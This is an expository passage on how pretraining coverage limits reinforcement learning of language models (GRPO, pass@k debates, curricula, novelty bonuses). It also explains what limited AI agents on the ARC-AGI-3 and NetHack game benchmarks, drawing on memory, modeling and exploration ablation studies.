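On many tasks, pretraining gives a language model a better chance of producing the target output than random guessing would. A program that picked words at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a given 14-word sentence about once in $10^{70}$ attempts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) used a famous film quote about a box of chocolates as the target. Qwen2-7B, a pretrained model, produced the quote exactly in 3.5% of its attempts before any reinforcement learning.

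Pretraining doesn't identify which answer will earn a reward, but it makes most of the model's attempts sensible, so the model seldom has to search blindly like an untrained agent. Suppose pretraining makes an agent 90% likely to choose correctly at each step of the 20-step combination lock. It then opens the lock in 12% of episodes, compared with about one in a million for random play. The success rate still falls exponentially with the length of the lock, so with 200 steps the same agent would succeed about once in 1.4 billion episodes.

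### Groups of failures

Under a pass/fail reward, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. The chance of getting a useful group depends on the model's success rate:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0016% |

If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only about one in 63 groups of 16 attempts will contain a success and teach it anything. Developers could use groups of 1,000 attempts, which would contain a success 63% of the time, but each group would take over 60 times as much computation. Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that the problems wasted this way are the ones a model most needs to learn from to solve anything new.

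A model with a low success rate can still improve, because each success makes the next one more likely. With a pass/fail reward for the film quote, Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 training steps and then climbed to a 99.9% success rate. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.48% and reached only 10%, and Qwen2-1.5B went from 0.31% to 0.71%. Clay and colleagues also trained versions of these models to avoid the quote. None produced it in 10,000 attempts, before or after reinforcement learning.

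### What poor coverage costs

Coverage is the amount of probability that a starting model already gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how it affects the cost of learning. They write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the pretrained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^*$ for the best policy under the training objective. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

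$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

A small coverage coefficient means good coverage. The training objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the pretrained model. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the pretrained model times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward.

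Suppose the only correct answer has a reward of 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The multiplier for the correct answer is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the pretrained model gives this answer 0.1% of the time, the best policy gives it 96% of the time. The coefficient is then 957, close to the 1,000 attempts the pretrained model needs on average to find the answer. If the original probability is one in a billion, the best policy gives the answer only 0.002% of the time, and the coefficient levels off at about 22,000. The coefficient has this exponential cap because the penalty for making an extremely unlikely answer common would exceed the reward.

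The theory counts how many answers the algorithm receives a reward for and how many it draws from the model, with the second count standing in for computation. Methods that only sample answers and update the model can need about as many rewards as the coverage coefficient, up to the cap. XPO, an earlier algorithm, adds an exploration bonus and needs at most a multiple of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rewards, however poor the coverage. Here $d$ is the number of features that describe an answer, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the final policy may fall short of the best.

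Few rewards are enough because the theory assumes that differences in reward depend linearly on the features. With ten features, a few dozen well-chosen answers might reveal how much each feature affects the reward. But an algorithm that has identified the features of a good answer may still be unable to produce one, just as a mathematician can know what a proof has to establish without being able to write it.

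Foster and colleagues proved that the computation can't be avoided in the same way. In simplified form, their bound is

$$T_{\text{comp}} \gtrsim \min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\ e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\},$$

where $T_{\text{comp}}$ is the number of answers drawn, $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and the symbol $\gtrsim$ ignores constant factors. The computation therefore grows at least in proportion to the coefficient until it reaches the exponential cap. An algorithm can escape the bound only by asking for a huge number of rewards, at least an eighth of the number of possible answers.

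The proof uses a problem with a single good answer, which the algorithm doesn't know and the pretrained model rarely gives. The algorithm can draw answers from the pretrained model until the good one appears, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ draws. Or it can try different parameter settings until one makes the good answer likely, but the number of settings to try grows exponentially with $d$.

Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps both the number of rewards and the number of samples near the minimum. It draws many answers from the pretrained model but obtains a reward only when an answer's features differ enough from those already scored. It then estimates the rewards of further samples and favors those with high estimates, ignoring the estimates for answers whose features are still too unlike those scored. The number of rewards stays small even if coverage is poor, while the number of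 samples grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient.

Exploration can take far less work if an algorithm can restart from any partial answer. A model that gives each correct action in the 20-step lock a probability of 1/2 has a coefficient of about a million for the whole sequence but only 2 for each step. Under a further assumption about the form of the best policy, Foster and colleagues replace the whole-sequence coefficient with a per-step one. Go-Explore reduces the work in a similar way by restoring saved games.

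These results concern linear softmax policies, which correspond roughly to language models in which training can change only the final layer. They also assume that the algorithm can learn about the model only by sampling from it. Real training changes many layers, and what a model learns on one problem can help it with another. The theorem therefore shows that poor coverage can make learning prohibitively hard in the worst case, but it doesn't predict how hard a particular task will be. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives an even more pessimistic worst-case result in a different setting, where any algorithm that learns from outcome rewards may need exponentially many of them to improve much on the pretrained model.

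### Losing coverage during training

A model can also start with good coverage and lose it during training. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure coverage by the average number of attempts a model needs to find a best answer. They construct a problem on which this number starts at six or less and becomes exponentially large under the plain policy gradient, even though the average reward keeps rising.

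A small example shows how this can begin. Suppose an answer worth 1 has a probability of 10%, an answer worth 0.9 has 70%, and a worthless answer has 20%, for an average reward of 0.73. If each answer has its own parameter, the policy gradient moves that parameter in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That product is +0.027 for the best answer and +0.119 for the second best. The second-best answer's parameter rises so much more that the best answer becomes less likely, even though the average reward improves.

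With a pass/fail reward on a single problem, the average reward is the probability of a correct answer, so raising the average reward also makes a correct answer more likely. But a model trains on many problems with shared parameters, so it can improve on some while losing rare successes on others.

Penalizing distance from the pretrained model doesn't prevent the collapse in Huang and colleagues' construction. A penalty weak enough to allow much improvement takes effect only after coverage has deteriorated. They recommend penalizing distance from a recent version of the model instead, and updating this reference repeatedly. Each stage then makes only a small change, but the model can move a long way over many stages. For linear softmax policies, they proved that several algorithms of this kind learn with an efficiency that depends on the pretrained model's coverage.

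### The dispute over new abilities

If reinforcement learning depends so heavily on what a model can already do, it may only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models' pass@k on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct.

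The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$.

Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2%. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve the second problem, which the original could solve given enough attempts.

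*SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of this narrowing to a "squeezing effect". When training penalizes an unlikely wrong answer, the answer that is already most likely gains the most probability. For example, if three answers have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, each with its own parameter, one large step against the 1% answer can raise the first to about 96% and cut the second to about 4%, even though the second was never sampled and may be correct. In the paper's GRPO experiments, pass@128 didn't rise steadily with more training.

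When $k$ is large, a model may solve some problems by lucky guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would get 64% of them within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25 problems from the original model and 23 out of 25 from the trained model. Guessing is also unlikely to explain their programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

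Later comparisons mostly support them. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model solved only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved each one within 64 attempts.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from how often the models finished within the limit. With higher limits, the trained models were mainly more reliable. Successes on problems that the original model had got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse cases, added at most 2.1 points on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang sampled again or read the solutions.

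Eight attempts is a lenient test for new abilities, because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight about two times in three. Many apparent discoveries should therefore be luck, so the small net gain is strong evidence that reinforcement learning added few new abilities to these models. But the original models had already learned to reason at length, mostly from the output of stronger models, so there may have been less for reinforcement learning to add.

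### Tool use and longer training

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can add new abilities comes from tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. In their "bridge" questions, the agent must use one search result to decide what to search for next. For example, it needs the name of a film's director before it can look up the director's nationality.

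With one attempt, the trained agent scored 33.5%, slightly below the original's 36.3%. With 64 attempts, it solved 81 of 100 questions and the original solved 77, so the gap changed in the opposite direction from what Yue and colleagues had found. The trained agent solved five questions that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved. A split at least this favorable would occur by chance about 11% of the time, but the same split also appeared on a set of simpler search questions, which makes luck less likely. Training on expert demonstrations of the same 200 practice problems lowered the bridge score to 73.

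Zhai and colleagues call this a genuine expansion of ability, but their analysis of the mechanism suggests a more modest change. Neither agent benefited from more than about two searches. Training mainly made the agent more likely to use strategies that the original agent already used and that more often led to a correct answer. This can raise pass@64 if the successful strategies were previously too rare to appear in 64 attempts.

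Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, ran a more controlled test with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying them in that order turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Qu trained three small models until they could perform each operation almost perfectly, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two to four operations.

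None of the models solved any held-out problems before reinforcement learning. Afterward, two still solved none, while the third reached 48%. Qu's logs showed that the third model had already solved six of 2,000 practice problems before reinforcement learning, with 64 attempts at each, so training had some successes to reinforce. After one of the failed models saw just 100 worked combinations, reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 from 6% to 45% and its pass@64 from 18% to 48%. Knowing every component of a solution was therefore not enough without an occasional complete success, but with a few successes, training greatly increased the number of problems a model could solve.

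Longer training may also help. The 2025 ProRL paper reported that prolonged reinforcement learning enlarged the set of problems a model could solve, though its method also resets the reference model, as Huang and colleagues recommend. Du and colleagues trained a small model for 2,000 more steps after it had apparently stopped improving, and its accuracy, ignoring answer format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They didn't check whether the original model could already solve the additional problems if given many attempts. In Yang's comparison, the later ProRL v2 improved on physics mainly by finishing within its token limit, which is evidence against longer training alone greatly enlarging the set of problems a model can solve.

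### What pass@k measures

Pass@k measures what a model can find with a given number of attempts and a way to recognize success, but it can't prove that an ability is absent. A model that fails 256 times may have a success rate of zero or one in 10,000. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so they restrict the comparison to practical values of $k$.

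The result also depends on the sampling settings, the length limit and the task. Suppose training raises an agent's reliability on each step from 90% to 99%. In a test of single steps, this looks like sharpening an existing ability. But if a job requires 100 independent steps and allows no mistakes, the success rate rises from about one in 38,000 to 37%. With 64 attempts at the whole job, the original agent would almost certainly fail every time and the trained one would almost certainly succeed at least once, so the same improvement looks like a new ability.

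It is therefore more useful to ask, as Qu does, what training can do from a particular starting point than to ask whether reinforcement learning "creates" abilities. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, often after short training runs. It supports the view that ordinary reinforcement learning is limited when successes are too rare, but not that there is a fixed limit to what longer training or larger models can learn.

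### Making success reachable

A curriculum can give the model problems that it occasionally solves, then harder ones as it improves. Cai and colleagues sampled up to 256 attempts per problem to find the edge of the model's ability. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near that edge, then trained it with GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty.

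Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions supplied part of what the models would otherwise have had to discover, so the gain isn't due to reinforcement learning alone. But 20 solutions per round is far fewer than training entirely on a teacher's work would use. Yue and colleagues had also found that learning from a stronger model's solutions, unlike reinforcement learning, expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

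Dense rewards, which give credit for partial progress, can also help a model learn a task at which it rarely succeeds. Clay and colleagues tried this on one AIME problem, which their model initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. Pass/fail rewards raised that rate to 10%, while credit for five intermediate parts of the solution raised it to 92%. For the film quote, a reward based on how many letters had to change raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, compared with 10% under the pass/fail reward.

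Rare successes don't fully explain the difference on the AIME problem. With a 3.9% success rate, nearly half of all groups of 16 would contain a success, and Qwen2-7B had learned the film quote from a similar starting point with pass/fail rewards alone. When Clay and colleagues started from a version trained to avoid the answer, the dense reward taught it some of the intermediate steps, but it never reached the correct answer in their tests. Dense rewards can replace a lot of exploration, but someone has to know which intermediate steps deserve credit, which here required knowing the solution to the problem.

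### Rewarding novelty in language

Some researchers instead encourage the model to explore. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) surveys bonuses for uncertain predictions, rare answers, differences in meaning, and the prediction errors that RND uses in video games. This is difficult because language allows endless trivial variations, such as rewording a failed proof, which makes it new without improving it.

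Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty with the model's own internal representations. They average the model's final hidden states over an answer to get a list of numbers, $h$, and calculate

$$h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top,$$

where the $h_j$ are the representations of the answers used for comparison, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant. For example, suppose representations have two numbers, $\lambda$ is 1, and nine earlier answers all have the representation $(1,0)$. Another answer like them gets a bonus of 0.1, while an answer with the representation $(0,1)$ gets 1.

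On AIME 2024, a model trained with this bonus matched GRPO's pass@256 with 80 attempts. Its answers to other mathematics problems were also less likely under the original model than GRPO's were, so it was doing more than repeating the original's most likely solutions. However, its scores were slightly lower when it had few attempts. In separate tests, Tuyls and colleagues used novelty to choose which of a model's answers to check. This helped strong models most, while weak ones gained nothing or did worse. It also failed at high sampling temperatures, which make outputs more random. The researchers suspect that incoherent answers counted as novel, much as television static does for a game-playing agent rewarded for novelty.

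Other bonuses have done worse. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment with search agents, a reward for retrieving a new combination of documents lowered the number of bridge questions solved from 81 to 78. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026), an RND bonus tested at several strengths reduced accuracy on mathematics on average. But at several of these strengths, a separate student model trained from the explorer, the model that received the bonus, did better than the ordinary method. GowU similarly separates exploration from policy learning.

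Adding a novelty bonus directly to the reward is risky in GRPO. If two attempts both fail and get bonuses of 0.01 and 0.03, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into scores of −1 and +1, as if one had passed. If all attempts in a group fail, the update therefore depends entirely on novelty, however small the bonus. *ExTra* (2026) describes a method that adds the bonus after this scaling and gives it only to correct answers. This bonus can't help when every attempt fails, so on very hard problems the method also generates new attempts from partial answers.

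### Coverage and AIXI's prior

Pretraining resembles a universal prior in that both give an agent a head start before it sees its task. The resemblance is partly mathematical. If a program of $\ell$ bits describes the true environment, the probability of any sequence of observations in that environment is at most $2^\ell$ times its probability under AIXI's prior. The coverage coefficient similarly limits how many times more probable a response can be under the target policy than under the pretrained model. In this sense, a coefficient of 1,024 corresponds to a program of 10 bits.

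A poor starting point hurts search much more than prediction. Solomonoff induction makes a number of errors at most proportional to $\ell$, so raising $\ell$ from 10 bits to 20 only doubles the limit. With the same increase, an agent that has to find a good answer by sampling needs about 1,000 times as many attempts.

AIXI's prior is over environments, whereas coverage concerns answers or actions. AIXI's planner considers every possible action, but a dogmatic prior can assign high probability to the right action being fatal, so the agent never takes it. A language model with poor coverage may have no false belief about the right answer but give it very low probability. Because the model samples its tokens at random, it would eventually produce the answer, unlike the dogmatic agent, though perhaps not in any realistic amount of time.

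AIXI gives every computable environment a weight of at least $2^{-\ell}$, but pretraining provides no similar guarantee. A language model's probabilities depend on the text people have written and on how developers trained the model, so it may be extremely unlikely to produce a short, correct proof that is unusual. AIXI can also learn from failures that give GRPO no learning signal.

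## What limited AI agents in unfamiliar games

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights between attempts, but an agent can also learn within a single attempt, by acting, observing the result and using it to choose the next action. Games without instructions test this ability. The most closely watched set is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Language models scored below 1% on it that month and 100% by December. During that period, researchers tested their agents with parts removed, and the results give some evidence about what the early agents lacked.

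### Rules and goals left unstated

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, 25 of them public. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or, in some games, click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The only reward is reaching the next level. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones with new rules. In the game g50t, for example, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to use these ghosts to hold switches open.

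According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so an agent can't rely on what it has read. The designers also checked that luck wasn't enough to win by requiring a random player to fail every level after the first in runs of a million steps. The first level is deliberately easy, and in the game ls20 a random player has a 1 in 355 chance of winning it. The first reward is therefore much easier to reach than the first key in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

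To check that people could solve the games, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games they had never seen, with about ten people per game. It kept a game only if at least two people completed every level, which is what it means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. But the counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to only 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. Only 2 of 14 people finished the game bp35.

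### How the score treats wasted actions

The score for a level depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with a human baseline. If the baseline is $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the level score is

$$S = \min\left\{\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,\ 1.15\right\}.$$

Suppose the baseline for a level is 10 actions. An agent that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. An agent that takes 9 gets the maximum of 115%, which can make up for a slower result on another level. Later levels have more weight. In a game with six levels, the first is worth 1/21 of the total and the last 6/21. An agent can't score more than the combined weight of the levels it completes, so an agent that stops after three of the six levels gets at most 29%.

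At launch, the baseline was the second-best human player on each level. In April 2026, the foundation changed it to the median of the players who completed the level and raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. One reason was that an early choice in at least one level could make the shortest solution impossible, so the second-best player's count depended partly on luck. The changes added about half a percentage point to scores, so they explain almost none of the later progress.

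The score doesn't distinguish exploration from planning. An agent that spends 90 actions finding out how a level works and then solves it in 10 gets the same score as an agent that understands the level immediately but takes 100 actions to solve it. Separating the effects of exploration and planning requires experiments that change one part of an agent at a time.

### Exhaustive search

In 2025, before the full release, the foundation held a competition on six preview games. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley entered an agent that had no language model and learned nothing from one level to the next. As they describe in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the agent divides each frame into single-colored regions and ranks them by how much they look like buttons. It records every screen it has seen and what each action did there. If the current screen has no promising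 untested action, the agent takes the shortest known route to a screen that does.

With up to 96,000 steps per game, this agent solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels. With 4,000 steps, it solved 19, compared with 9 for a random player. On the three private games, the random player solved 6 levels, while a GPT-4.1 agent that wrote code to play the games solved 5. At that time, remembering past attempts was more useful than a language model's ideas about what to try.

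Exhaustive search works only while the number of possible screens stays manageable. The agent got stuck at the third level of ls20 and the sixth level of another game, ft09. Exhaustive search also requires a deterministic game in which the screen shows everything relevant, and it uses so many actions that it would score almost nothing under the current rules. If a person needs 50 actions and the search needs 5,000, the level score is 0.01%.

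### From 0.5% to 100%

When the full set of games came out in March 2026, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models. An agent would get about the same score by completing only the first level, at human pace, in one game out of ten. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78% by July.

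A harness is the software around a language model that gives it memory, tools and a loop in which to act. Late that month, OpenAI argued that the official harness, which dropped the model's private reasoning after every move, was responsible for much of Sol's low score. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported that Sol solved all six levels of the game cd82 once the harness kept that reasoning and condensed it when it became too long. No leading model had got past the first level of cd82 on the official leaderboard. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

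The foundation then began testing models in two ways. Its standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes down, while a "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

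With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on its reasoning setting. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% across all settings. The model could evidently explore and plan well enough to solve these games, but it lost much of what it had worked out when it had to rely on its own notes. Forgetting may also look like poor exploration, because an agent that doesn't remember a test may repeat it.

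Memory isn't the whole story, since scores with the standard harness rose too. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results that the foundation published on December 4:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

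Better models therefore account for much of the rise from 0.5%. Some of the improvement may come from training on similar games, as the foundation believes happened with its two earlier tests. In the foundation's separate competition for open-source agents that can run offline, the winning entry scored 72.56%.

### A complete record of the game

In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested memory more directly. They took an ordinary coding agent, which can write notes, save files and run programs, and added a log of every action and resulting screen that the agent can search with code. They changed nothing else about the agent. Across three leading models, the log raised the average score on the public games by 18.0 percentage points. GPT-5.5's score rose from 24.0% to 41.2%.

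The log helped more when the agent could analyze it with code. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only read the log, and 27.2% when it could also search the text. Adding Python raised the score to 38.3%, and letting the agent write and edit files raised it to 41.2%. The log without Python, or Python without the log, scored well below the two together. Fox and colleagues also deleted the agent's own files after every call to the model. This lowered the score by about four points for the agent without a log but barely affected the agent with one, presumably because it could reconstruct whatever it needed.

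The log helped most in games where the current screen doesn't reveal the rules. In m0r0, the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. With the log, the agent wrote a program that predicted how the blocks would move and used it to search for routes of more than 50 actions. Only the log was added, so in that sense the gain came from memory, but the agent used that memory to build a model and plan with it.

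Exploration probably still mattered. GPT-5.5's score rose from 41.2% to 60.1% when Fox and colleagues counted only the best of its five runs at each game. With the same tools, it often solved a game in one run and failed it in another. The researchers suggest that some of this variation reflects failures to explore, although the scores alone can't confirm it.

### Models that an agent can run and check

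The harness in Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Schema* (2026) makes model-building explicit. The agent writes a program that predicts the next screen from the current one and the chosen action. It then works through a cycle:

1. It runs the program on every past action and corrects it where the predictions don't match what happened.
2. It searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, or that would settle an open question about the rules.
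3. It carries out the sequence one action at a time, and the harness stops it at the first wrong prediction.

Schema scored 99.2% on the public games with Claude Fable 5, while the same model scored 58.7% in an ordinary coding harness. Schema completed all 183 levels, using 57% as many actions as the human baseline.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zeng and colleagues ran a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten public games with the longest human solutions. The full version scored 72.9%. The score fell to 62.3% without the check against past actions, to 59.2% without the search, and to 58.8% when the agent described the rules in prose instead of a program. It fell furthest, to 52.4%, when the harness no longer stopped the agent at a wrong prediction.

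Modeling and planning therefore both contributed. On the fifth level of ls20, the version without search planned poorly. Its program passed all 252 checks, so its model fit everything it had seen, but it worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, while the full system took 65. On the second level, the version that didn't stop at wrong predictions assumed that refueling stations were reusable. It carried on for 42 actions after the first sign that they weren't, and ran out of energy at an empty station. It already had the evidence it needed, so more exploration wouldn't have helped.

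Schema also did well on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules in which a wrong answer can lose the agent a life. In one game, the agent can ask whether strings of its choice satisfy a secret rule before it has to classify new strings. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won 11 of the 21 public games and lost 96 lives with a basic harness. With Schema, it won 19 and lost 34 lives. According to Zeng and colleagues, Schema was more systematic in choosing questions that would distinguish between competing rules. Writing the rules as a program seems to have improved exploration too, probably because a precise hypothesis makes it easier to see what to test.

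### Exploration aimed at gaps in the model

Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, provide the most direct test of exploration. Their agent also writes a program that predicts the game. In addition, it keeps a table of what each action has done to each type of object in each kind of situation. It gives each entry a priority of

$$1 - \frac{\text{count of the most common outcome}}{1 + \text{number of observations}}.$$

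If the agent has clicked a red square once, the priority is 0.5. After nine clicks with the same result, it falls to 0.1. If five of the nine clicks changed the square's color and four did nothing, it stays at 0.5. The games are deterministic, so a mixed record means the result depends on something missing from the agent's model. The agent can look for the missing condition, for instance by clicking the square when it has a different neighbor.

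This approach resembles Inq's rule of exploring where it expects to learn, but it uses a simple count instead of a calculation over all possible environments. Unlike a novelty bonus that rewards any new screen, it gives no special value to a new screen where the agent already knows what its actions do.

With Claude Opus 4.8, the full system scored 78.4% on the public games and completed 20 of the 25. Without the table, it scored 58.2% and completed 12. The largest differences came in games where the version without the table never discovered a rule it needed. In g50t and dc22, it repeated similar sequences of actions and left other interactions untested. In sc25, it missed a projectile. Random exploration didn't solve the problem and often disrupted plans that would have worked.

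However, some of the 20-point gain came from better modeling. Courtis and colleagues also gave several versions of the system the same recorded actions from g50t, so none could benefit from better exploration. The full version still made the most accurate predictions about situations it hadn't seen, because the table also influenced how it organized its program. The agent also sometimes wasted its extra exploration on objects that had nothing to do with the goal.

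An agent may not need such a table if its language model already chooses good experiments. Schema left that choice to Opus 4.8 and scored 86.1%. The two systems differ in too many ways to compare fairly, but Schema's result makes it hard to argue that these games require a separate exploration rule.

The main comparisons, in percent, are:

| What the researchers added | Model | Without | With | Source of the gain |
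|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved reasoning | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 | Remembering |
| Searchable log | GPT-5.5 | 24.0 | 41.2 | Remembering |
| Program instead of prose | Opus 4.8, ten games | 58.8 | 72.9 | Modeling |
| Check against past actions | Opus 4.8, ten games | 62.3 | 72.9 | Modeling |
| Stop at a wrong prediction | Opus 4.8, ten games | 52.4 | 72.9 | Noticing model errors |
| Search inside the program | Opus 4.8, ten games | 59.2 | 72.9 | Planning |
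| Exploration priorities | Opus 4.8 | 58.2 | 78.4 | Exploring, partly modeling |

These gains rule out a single missing component as the explanation for the agents' failures, but they don't show which component matters most, because the models, games and starting points differ. In the Schema and OPINE-World experiments, removing any one of several components lowered an otherwise capable agent's score by 10 to 20 points. A large share of the failures involved agents that had already had the right experience but then lost it, misread it or didn't use it.

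All the results in the table except GPT-6 Astra's come from the public games, which are easier than the private ones and which harness designers can study. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes a harness from Duke University, where Fox and colleagues work, that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Skepticism about public scores mattered more in the spring, before GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on the semi-private games with a general-purpose harness.

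### NetHack: long games and permanent death

NetHack, a dungeon game from the 1980s, is difficult for almost the opposite reasons. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about its rules. But the game generates a new dungeon for each run, chance affects many outcomes, and the run ends if the character dies. Winning requires descending through more than 50 levels, which can take tens of thousands of actions.

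The usual progress measure is the share of human players who went on to win from a point similar to the one the agent reached, judged by its deepest dungeon level and highest experience level. A score of 25% therefore means that a quarter of those players won, not that the agent completed a quarter of the game.

Fox and colleagues let agents play five games in a row and kept the log after each death. The log improved scores only modestly in the first game. Over five games, the best score averaged 24.5% for GPT-5.6 with the log and 13.5% without it. For Kimi K3, an open-weight model, the averages were 11.3% and 5.1%. The best first game reached 25.7%, above the previous single-game record of 20.6%. The best result within a series of five was 40.8%.

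The agent could learn from fatal mistakes because the log was kept after the character died. But all five games in a series used the same random seed, which fixes how the game generates its dungeon, so the agent may have learned facts about that particular dungeon as well as lessons that would apply in any game. The 40.8% figure is therefore a good measure of learning over repeated attempts, but a poor guide to how an agent would do in a dungeon it had never seen.

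Much of weaker models' difficulty is in carrying out ordinary actions. For *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) wrote 78 small programs for tasks such as exploring a level, fighting a monster or leaving a shop. The language model chose a program, which then made the individual moves. Average progress across 14 models rose from 0.69% to 1.98%, and the cost of a game fell by 86%. GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games, compared with 3% when it chose every move itself.

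These programs contain human knowledge about how to explore, so they don't show that the models had learned to explore. Like Wayfarer's skills in Atari games, they also make credit assignment easier and give the model fewer chances to make mistakes. When Cupiał and colleagues trained two small models by reinforcement learning, the average gain in dungeon depth was 7.2 times as large with the programs as without them. Even so, GPT-5 was far from winning the game.

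### What the games leave out

ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that affect the game. An agent can think for an hour, run a million simulated moves and test its theory against every past screen without losing any points. The benchmark therefore comes close to the theorists' assumption that planning can use unlimited computation, and its scores are weak evidence of how well an agent would do with limited time or computation. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game.

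The games are also deterministic, and nothing happens while the agent thinks. One wrong prediction therefore proves that a program is wrong, so Schema can stop immediately and OPINE-World can treat mixed results as a sign of a missing rule. In a game with dice, a correct model will often fail to predict the next screen. Courtis and colleagues acknowledge that their system would need major changes to handle chance.

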